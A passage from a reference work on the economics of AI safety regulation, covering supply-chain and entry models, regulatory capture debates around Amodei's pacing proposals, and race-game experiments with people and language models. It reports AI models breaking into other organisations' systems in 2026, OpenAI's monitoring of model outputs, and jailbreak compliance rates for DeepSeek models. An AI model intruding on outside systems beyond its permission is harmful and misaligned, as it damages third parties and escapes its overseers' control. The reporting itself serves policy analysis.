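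The closest match is Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*. A credence good is one whose quality customers may be unable to judge even after using it, such as legal advice. Two AI providers each choose a reliable or an unreliable system and then set prices. The reliable one is slower and costs more to run, and only some customers understand the evidence that it is better. Its perceived advantage is

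share of customers who understand × value of reliability − inconvenience of a slower system.

Suppose, as an invented example, that reliability is worth 2 to each customer, the inconvenience is 0.2, the extra running cost is 0.3, and the fixed cost of a reliable system is 0.3. Customers also prefer one provider or the other for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface, and the strength of this preference is 1 in the model's units. If both providers offer unreliable systems, each earns 0.5.

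| Customers who understand | Gain from being the only reliable provider, before fixed cost | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | Both unreliable |
| 50% | 0.18 | Both unreliable |
| 70% | 0.35 | One reliable |
| 100% | 0.63 | Both reliable |

In the first row, welfare would be 0.45 higher with one reliable provider and 0.90 higher with two, but neither provider gains by improving. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Providers can pay for certification that more customers understand, but it may cost more than the extra sales bring in. Liability does not depend on customers' understanding. If it added 0.9 per customer to the cost of an unreliable system, one provider would become reliable even in the first row.

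A minimum standard would make both providers reliable but raise their prices from 1 to 1.3, because a reliable system costs more to run for every customer. The providers could not pass the fixed cost on to customers, so each one's profit would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues assume a set number of providers. If entering this market also cost 0.25, two firms could enter profitably without the standard but not with it.

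## Do safety rules raise spending, block entry or backfire?

A rule that requires one company to make its product safer can change how much other companies spend on safety and whether they stay in the market. Models of AI supply chains give different results for the effect on spending. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule can make a product less safe, while Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never reduces safety investment unless it drives companies away from AI.

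### How a weak rule can lower safety

In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a general developer builds a system and a specialist, such as a company that serves hospitals or law firms, then improves it and sells it. Each can add performance and safety. In their basic example, every unit of either attribute brings in revenue of 1, the companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of what it adds. A company's profit is therefore

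0.5 × (final performance + final safety) − (performance it adds)² − (safety it adds)².

An extra unit of safety earns each company 0.5, so each adds safety until the next unit would cost more than 0.5, which happens at 0.25 units. Each company also adds 0.25 units of performance for the same reason. The product ends up with 0.5 units each of safety and performance, and each company makes a profit of 0.375.

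Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4. The product already passes with 0.5, but the general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 however little safety the developer adds. If the developer adds none, final safety falls to 0.4, and the developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. It therefore leaves all the safety work to the specialist.

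The table applies the model's formulas to several rules.

| Minimum for the general developer | Minimum for the final product | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.661 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A rule on the specialist alone backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by cutting its effort than it would save. Above 0.5, the minimum exceeds what the companies would have achieved without it, so safety rises, but the specialist makes most of the safety effort. Above about 2.4, the two companies cannot both cover their costs, so nobody builds the product.

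Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both attributes without a rule, then some weak rule on the specialist backfires. Rules can still backfire when the companies negotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the rule. In 49,686 simulated combinations of rules and shares, they found backfiring under each of three ways of bargaining. Weak rules on both companies can backfire too. With minimums of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the product, final safety is 0.45.

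### When a rule helps both companies

In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as without a rule and both companies earn more. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, but the company that pays for it receives only half, so without a rule each company adds half as much safety as would maximise their joint profit. The two minimums make each company add 0.5, the amount that does maximise it.

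A promise would not achieve this. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist could raise its profit from 0.438 to 0.5 by adding 0.25 instead of 0.5. The developer would expect this and break the promise first. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that both companies would be willing to pay for.

A rule on the general developer alone never backfires in this model. In the example, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so any extra safety from the developer reaches the customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. The model partly supports this view, because it shows a danger in weak rules that apply only to uses. But the highest joint profit in the example requires rules for both companies.

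### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy studies two minimum requirements, one for the safety data behind each finished product and one for the provider's own data. The five-firm example from the discussion of shared providers illustrates both. Suppose access to AI is worth 100 to each firm before accident and training costs.

| Rule | Provider's data | Data each firm adds | Safety data behind each product |
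|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| At least 25 behind each product | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| At least 40 behind each product | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| At least 100 behind each product | Provider leaves | – | – |
| At least 400 from the provider | 400 | 10 | 30 |
| At least 1,200 from the provider | 1,200 | 0 | 34.6 |
| At least 1,600 from the provider | Provider leaves | – | – |

A weak safety minimum for products changes nothing because the firms already exceed it. A stricter one makes them collect more data, and the provider does not cut back. But if the minimum exceeds about 95, compliance uses up so much of the value of AI that the provider cannot charge enough to pay for training.

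A minimum requirement for the provider mostly shifts work from the firms to the provider. A minimum of 400 maximizes industry profit without making the products safer. The firms gain 25 in total and the provider loses 12.5. Products become safer only when the minimum exceeds 900, the point at which the firms stop adding their own data.

More safety can be worse by Tsoy's benchmarks. The safety minimum of 40 lowers industry profit by 6.8 per firm and welfare by about 2, if accidents do no harm beyond what the firms already pay for.

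The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. If the government paid half the cost of the firms' own data, the safety of each product would rise from 30 to 42, even though the provider would cut its data from 100 to 25. If the government paid half the provider's cost instead, the provider would increase its data from 100 to 400, but the firms would collect less of their own and safety would stay at 30.

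Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to their not modeling competition or bargaining directly. A small change to their example suggests that the form of payment matters most. Suppose the general developer invests first and then negotiates a one-off fee, instead of getting a fixed share of revenue. The fee equals half of what the two companies gain from the deal, after subtracting the specialist's costs. Without a rule, the developer now adds 0.25 of safety and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

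A minimum of 0.7 does not lower this total. If the developer added nothing, the specialist would have to do all the work, which would cost it 0.49 instead of 0.25 and reduce the fee it would pay. The developer's profit from safety would fall from 0.188 to 0.105. The minimum therefore no longer backfires, even though costs are still quadratic and there is still no competition.

Safety rules can therefore backfire when the general developer can leave compliance costs to the specialist without losing income. This is possible under a fixed revenue share but not in Tsoy's model, because the provider's fee there depends on how much work its system saves the firms. Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule.

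### Fixed compliance costs

A rule can also affect safety by changing which companies are in the market. Some compliance costs, such as writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor, are about the same for every company. Others, such as checking a model's answers, grow with sales.

Suppose a large developer has yearly revenue of $5 billion and an entrant would have $60 million. Before compliance costs, each keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, which is $1 billion for the large developer and $12 million for the entrant. If a yearly audit costs $15 million regardless of company size, the large developer loses 1.5 percent of its profit. The entrant would lose $3 million a year, so it stays out. A charge of 0.6 percent of revenue would cost the two companies about as much in total as two audits, but the entrant would pay only $360,000 and would still enter.

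The cost of audits also depends on how many models a company has. If every model needs its own $15 million audit, a company with $600 million in revenue from one model can easily pay. A company with the same revenue from ten specialised models would owe $150 million, more than its profit of $120 million.

Delay can also cost entrants more than incumbents. amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, warns that a shortage of approved assessors could have the same effect as a ban. If the entrant spends $4 million a month while it waits nine months for an assessor, the wait costs it $36 million, more than twice the price of the audit. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

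Fixed costs also reduce the number of firms when all are the same size. The earlier formula, √(S/σ), gives five firms when customers spend 100 and each firm has a fixed cost of 4. Adding a compliance cost of 2.25 per firm reduces the number to four. Losing a firm may raise or lower safety. In the earlier example of a research race, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, having four firms instead of five lowers the risk from 44 to 43 percent.

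### What a size exemption does

Lawmakers can protect entrants by exempting small companies. *New York's RAISE Act* (Mondaq) describes a state law that applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, in line with California's law.

The effect on safety depends on how much harm a small developer can do. Suppose an audit lowers a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 to 1 percent, and an accident at the large developer does $1 billion of harm. The table shows expected harm per year in millions of dollars. In one column, the harm from an accident is proportional to the developer's revenue, and in the other, an accident at the entrant also does $1 billion of harm.

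| Rule | Does the entrant sell? | Harm proportional to revenue | Same harm at any developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | Yes | 40.5 | 80 |
| Audits for everyone | No | 10 | 10 |
| Audits with a size exemption | Yes | 10.5 | 50 |
| Audits for everyone, government pays for the entrant's | Yes | 10.1 | 20 |

If harm is proportional to revenue, the exemption brings in a competitor with almost no loss of safety. If a small developer can do as much harm as a large one, the exemption makes expected harm five times what it would be without the entrant. Paying for the audit with public money avoids most of that increase, but it is worthwhile only if the entrant's contribution to the market exceeds the cost.

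An exemption can also discourage growth. With a revenue threshold of $500 million and the same costs as before, a company just below the threshold makes a profit of $100 million. To make the same profit after paying for the audit, it needs revenue of $575 million, so it may prefer to stay small. A charge that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this jump in cost.

An exemption also leaves the entrant less constrained than the incumbent, and Jagadeesan and colleagues find that an entrant in that position needs less data.

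### Raising rivals' costs

Large companies sometimes support rules that cost them money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how this can be profitable. A company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by enough. The competitors then sell less or charge more, and the company wins customers or can raise its own price. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the company to lose money while it waits for a rival to give up.

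Suppose two firms sell the same product, compete on output and face the price

price = 100 − total output.

If two firms each have a unit cost of 40, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns a profit of 400. A rule then raises the larger firm's unit cost to 42 and the smaller firm's to 48.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 63.3 |
| Larger firm's profit | 400 | 455 |
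| Smaller firm's profit | 400 | 235 |

The larger firm earns more even though its costs have risen. In this market, a firm gains from a rule whenever its rival's unit cost rises more than twice as much as its own.

A fixed cost, by contrast, does not change how much a firm wants to sell, so it helps the incumbent only if it keeps a competitor out. Suppose the smaller firm must pay 350 to enter and would earn 400 before that cost. It enters if there is no rule, but stays out if both firms must also pay 100 for an audit. The incumbent then charges 70 and earns 800 after paying for its audit, twice what it would have earned with a competitor and no rule.

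### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the leading AI companies to slow down together. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November and outlined a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the law would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block unsafe models. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

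Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models. He wrote that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

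Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explicitly applies the theory of raising rivals' costs to Anthropic, which had offered to accept outside evaluators on its own and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Il Foglio argues that a constraint a company imposes on itself becomes an advantage only if the state extends it to others. It also cites Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", for rules supported both by people with moral reasons and by people who profit, and says that in this case the same person is both.

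The proposed exemption weakens the argument about fixed costs. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the rules would apply only to the most advanced developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives thresholds from an earlier Anthropic framework, which would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The $60 million entrant in the example would pay nothing unless its research budget exceeded $1 billion. But a challenger just above the threshold might pay as much for audits as a company twenty times its size.

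The exemption also leaves a safety gap if small models are dangerous. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and change. Lowering the threshold to include them would strengthen the case that the rules block entry.

Pacing is harder to explain as a way to raise rivals' costs. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race, which makes its motives worth questioning. But a limit on capability stops the leader first, and its rivals can keep advancing until they reach it. A waiting period narrows the lead only temporarily. If a leader is four months ahead and must wait three, its rival comes within a month of it, but the gap reopens when the rival reaches the same level and has to wait too. The power to block releases could favour Anthropic more clearly if regulators used it mainly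 against open-weight models, which compete with its paid ones.

Amodei answers the charge of capture partly by arguing that it depends on what a rule contains. In an earlier exchange with Sacks, reported by Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies, including itself. He also argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this reference shows why that could matter. A firm that becomes careful alone loses profit to its careless rival, but both earn more if a law makes both careful. A firm can therefore sincerely want the law, as Bueno de Mesquita noted, while refusing to act alone.

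Sacks disputes that such a penalty exists. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they set the pace. He argued that they already face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish unpredictable models. If he is right, carelessness costs a firm money whatever its rival does. A large enough cost would work like the fine in the earlier example, and each firm would choose caution without a new law.

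Some evidence supports each side. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so a leading company can slow down somewhat on its own. But a six-week delay is weak evidence that it could wait much longer while its competitors continued. The two companies could also agree to slow down, as Sacks suggests, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by breaking the agreement. If they can watch each other closely, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, they may be able to slow down without a law.

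Anthropic's support for regulation does not show which explanation is right, because a company would support a rule that ended a prisoner's dilemma and also one that raised its rivals' costs. The first kind of rule raises the profits of every firm it covers, as in the last row of the table from Laufer and colleagues' model, while the second raises the profit of the company supporting it and lowers its rivals' profits. Even a rule that benefits every developer may be bad for the public if users lose more from slower progress than society gains in safety.

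Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) observed that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more than a start-up. Amodei does discuss liability in Part 2, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to burden its smaller rivals would have little reason to support keeping that liability.

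The quality of the audits matters to both sides. Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes links between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system that rates and assigns them so that companies can't choose the most lenient. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but worries that developers could game them. An audit that costs $15 million and doesn't reduce the large developer's 4 percent chance of an accident would still keep the $60 million entrant out of the market.

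## How well do the models' assumptions fit today's AI market?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of the models' assumptions much better than others. One of the best supported is that large developers face stricter rules than small ones, although the law separates the two groups differently than Jagadeesan and colleagues do.

### Who faces stricter rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models, regardless of revenue, must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with yearly revenue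 above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × tokens of training data,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer with a 100-billion-parameter model therefore reaches the EU threshold at about 17 trillion tokens and California's at about 170 trillion. If an entrant with such a model needs 10 trillion tokens to match the incumbent, it can catch up under lighter rules. If it needs 20 trillion, it comes under the same EU rules as the incumbent before it catches up. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, an entrant with the same limit as the incumbent needs just as much data.

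California's revenue test is more lenient toward entrants. A well-funded start-up can train a model as large as the incumbent's and face only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The rules tighten after it has won customers, a stage that Jagadeesan and colleagues do not model.

The legal duties also differ in kind from the model's safety constraint, because testing and disclosure take up a developer's time and staff but don't necessarily make its AI system worse.

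The same liability law can affect firms differently, depending on how much they can pay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand around the time it filed to sell shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could pay for all but the largest accidents. A start-up could not, and in Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that cannot pay its full liability releases its product too early.

A developer's reputation depends more on its competitors' safety than most of the models assume. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. An entrant's accident could therefore lead to stricter rules for the incumbent. If those rules exempted small companies, they would make entry even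 easier.

### Testing is cheap, but delay is not

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini. At that price, the $60 million entrant from the earlier example would lose 2 percent of its profit, and testing would hardly affect entry. But the estimate excludes the largest safety costs of 2026, which did not come from pre-release testing.

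In July 2026, one of OpenAI's systems broke into the AI start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems and expanding its monitoring. Detectors now check every token that a monitored model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If a laboratory monitored half of its computing work, the monitoring would use about 9 percent of its total computing power.

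This is the kind of divided resource that Jensen and colleagues describe. It also grows with use, so a small developer spends in proportion to its size, which would not be true of a fixed audit fee. Rebuilding research systems to isolate models is closer to a fixed cost. OpenAI reports that this rebuilding took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research.

Companies do not always spend what they announce. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it then had to a team working on how to control future AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept this promise.

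The safety investment Anthropic has reported is mostly staff and time. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and then, in November 2026, more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If those 100 cost $1 million each per year, the bill would be less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, annualized from $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The company mainly gives up the other work these people would have done.

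Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks may cost far more than testing. According to Mathur, Amodei considers the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, having it six weeks later would cost about $780 million at the third-quarter revenue rate, more than 3,000 times Wilson's estimate for testing.

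OpenAI has also accepted delays. It stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that type on hold, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Its safety requirements slow its releases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Models in which safety takes time or compute fit the leading developers better than Tsoy's model does, in which safety only costs money. Tsoy's assumption seems better suited to companies that build products on an existing AI model and test them for ordinary errors.

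These delays are also relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can see each other slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models in November. A rival that wanted to match the delay would have to take Anthropic's word for it until outside evaluators could confirm the delay.

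The companies also slowed down at different times. OpenAI announced its pause in August, but Anthropic saw no need for one then, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic's delay came three months later, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

### Entrants with weaker safeguards

Jagadeesan and colleagues predict that a less constrained entrant can overtake an incumbent with far more data. Some challengers have weaker safeguards. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference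 models.

DeepSeek's models were also less capable, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity. More than a year later, Chinese models are still generally six to 12 months behind American ones, according to an estimate Mathur reports. So weaker safeguards have not been enough to put these developers ahead. This doesn't refute the model, which gives an advantage only to an entrant with enough data and leaves out computing power. The comparison also can't show how much of DeepSeek's performance, if any, came from spending less on safety.

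Release dates give the clearest sign of the predicted effect. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result, Tech Trenches reports. Four months is between a third and two thirds of the usual gap between American and Chinese models. Caution can thus help a challenger catch up even if it doesn't affect how well the incumbent's model performs.

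A challenger that charges less may not need to catch up, a possibility that Jagadeesan and colleagues leave out. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, leaves open how much of the market will go to cheaper AI that is "good enough". Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, so anyone with enough technical skill can remove their safeguards. Entrants that compete on price could therefore spread less safe systems well before they reach the market-entry threshold.

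### Do customers reward safety?

CNAS expects demand for safety to depend on the buyer. Governments and businesses tend to avoid risk, while consumers often cannot judge it and may not bear the harm themselves. When a developer uses its most capable systems internally, there is no outside customer to demand safety. This argument is based on buyers' incentives, not purchasing data, but it suggests that no single model of demand fits the whole market. Models that assume buyers can observe safety best fit careful business buyers, and models that assume quality is hidden fit consumers.

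The stakes may also be rising fastest in developers' internal use of AI. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of whether customers punish carelessness. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent in the third quarter. That was slow for the company, but thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to how its models compared with rivals' in quality, and says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, whose own incident was at least as prominent. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest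 share offering on record.

Customers may still care about safety. Revenue might have grown faster without the incidents, and a customer who wanted to leave one of these companies would have found similar problems at its main rivals. In the coordination game at the start of this reference, customers can punish a careless firm only if a careful one exists. The victims were also outside organisations, so the harm was an externality, which the models of price competition leave out. A customer can be confident that a system is safe to use without knowing anything about the danger it poses to others.

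Surveys show that people are concerned about AI, but not that they would pay for safety. In a poll cited by CNAS, 57 percent of Americans said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Wilson argues that testing would increase trust and lead more businesses to adopt AI, which would make safety and sales complements. But people who consider AI risky may still choose the most capable product.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning that news of its training delay spread, but this is weak evidence that investors did not see caution as a serious cost either. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

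### The case for a race to the top

Companies might compete to be safer even if most customers are indifferent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He also accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

The argument in Amodei's second essay relies more on employees than on customers. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

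The first table in this reference can show when a recruiting advantage leads both developers to choose high safety. Suppose that if only one developer chooses high safety, it attracts staff worth b and its rival loses the same amount. The safer firm then earns 1 + b and its rival earns 8 − b. If b is above 2, each firm earns more with high safety whatever the other does. With b = 3, for example, a firm whose rival chooses high safety earns 6 with high safety and 5 with low safety. If its rival chooses low safety, it earns 4 with high safety and 3 with low safety. Both firms therefore choose high safety and earn 6 each, and neither has a recruiting advantage. If b is only 1, both still choose low safety.

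Recruits can therefore lead other developers to adopt a safety practice, but only if it costs those developers less than the recruits are worth to them. Publishing a risk report may meet this condition, but delaying a model's release by a year probably would not. Practices can also spread slowly. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own.

Amodei also thinks the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and he concedes that leading speeds up the whole field. Thezvi argues that the benefit doesn't justify the speedup, because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low and a company can set an example from second place. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. In response to doubts about Anthropic's motives, Amodei says the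 company has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

### The race game with human players

It is hard to tell from company announcements how one developer responds to another, because so much else changes at the same time. An experiment can hold the payoffs fixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time:

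- Safe moved a player forward one step and paid 1 if the opponent also played Safe, or 0.6 if not.
- Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid 2.4 against Safe, or 2 against Unsafe.

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player in front won a prize of 100, or the two shared it if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk times the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who finished behind kept their round payments, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

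The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In planned tests, Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how people played at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and no significant evidence that people's general attitude to risk predicted their choices.

The first result may have occurred because maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent both fall in the range where the two-policy version of this game has two equilibria. But a richer model, in which players can also copy their opponent's last move, predicts an abrupt change. At its main setting, players choose Unsafe 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. The model fitted people's behaviour best when Domingos and Han assumed that players respond only weakly to differences in payoffs. This is a reason for caution about any model that predicts a sudden switch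 when a parameter crosses a cut-off.

People responded to each other's choices, as players do in a coordination game. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 percent higher when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

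### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human players. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
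| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people's choices depended mainly on the opponent's last move, while no single factor explained much of the model's play. People also varied far more than most of the models. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into 11 common patterns of play, human games fell into all 11, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

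A language model can also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Changing the story used to present the same game changed the model's share of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. Qwen2.5-7B is not in the table, and the models that are may have understood the game better.

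Races with three to five players test whether more competitors mean less safety. Two small OpenAI models showed no steady change in unsafe play as the number of players grew. The effect of a player's position in the race depended on the prompt. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in the lead.

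Such games can show whether a mechanism is plausible, such as copying a rival's unsafe choice, but not how strongly real companies respond. A company decides over months, with lawyers, investors and regulators involved, and it usually doesn't know the odds. In this game, a player's unsafe choices can also destroy only that player's own winnings, so the results are more relevant to ordinary accidents than to shared catastrophes.
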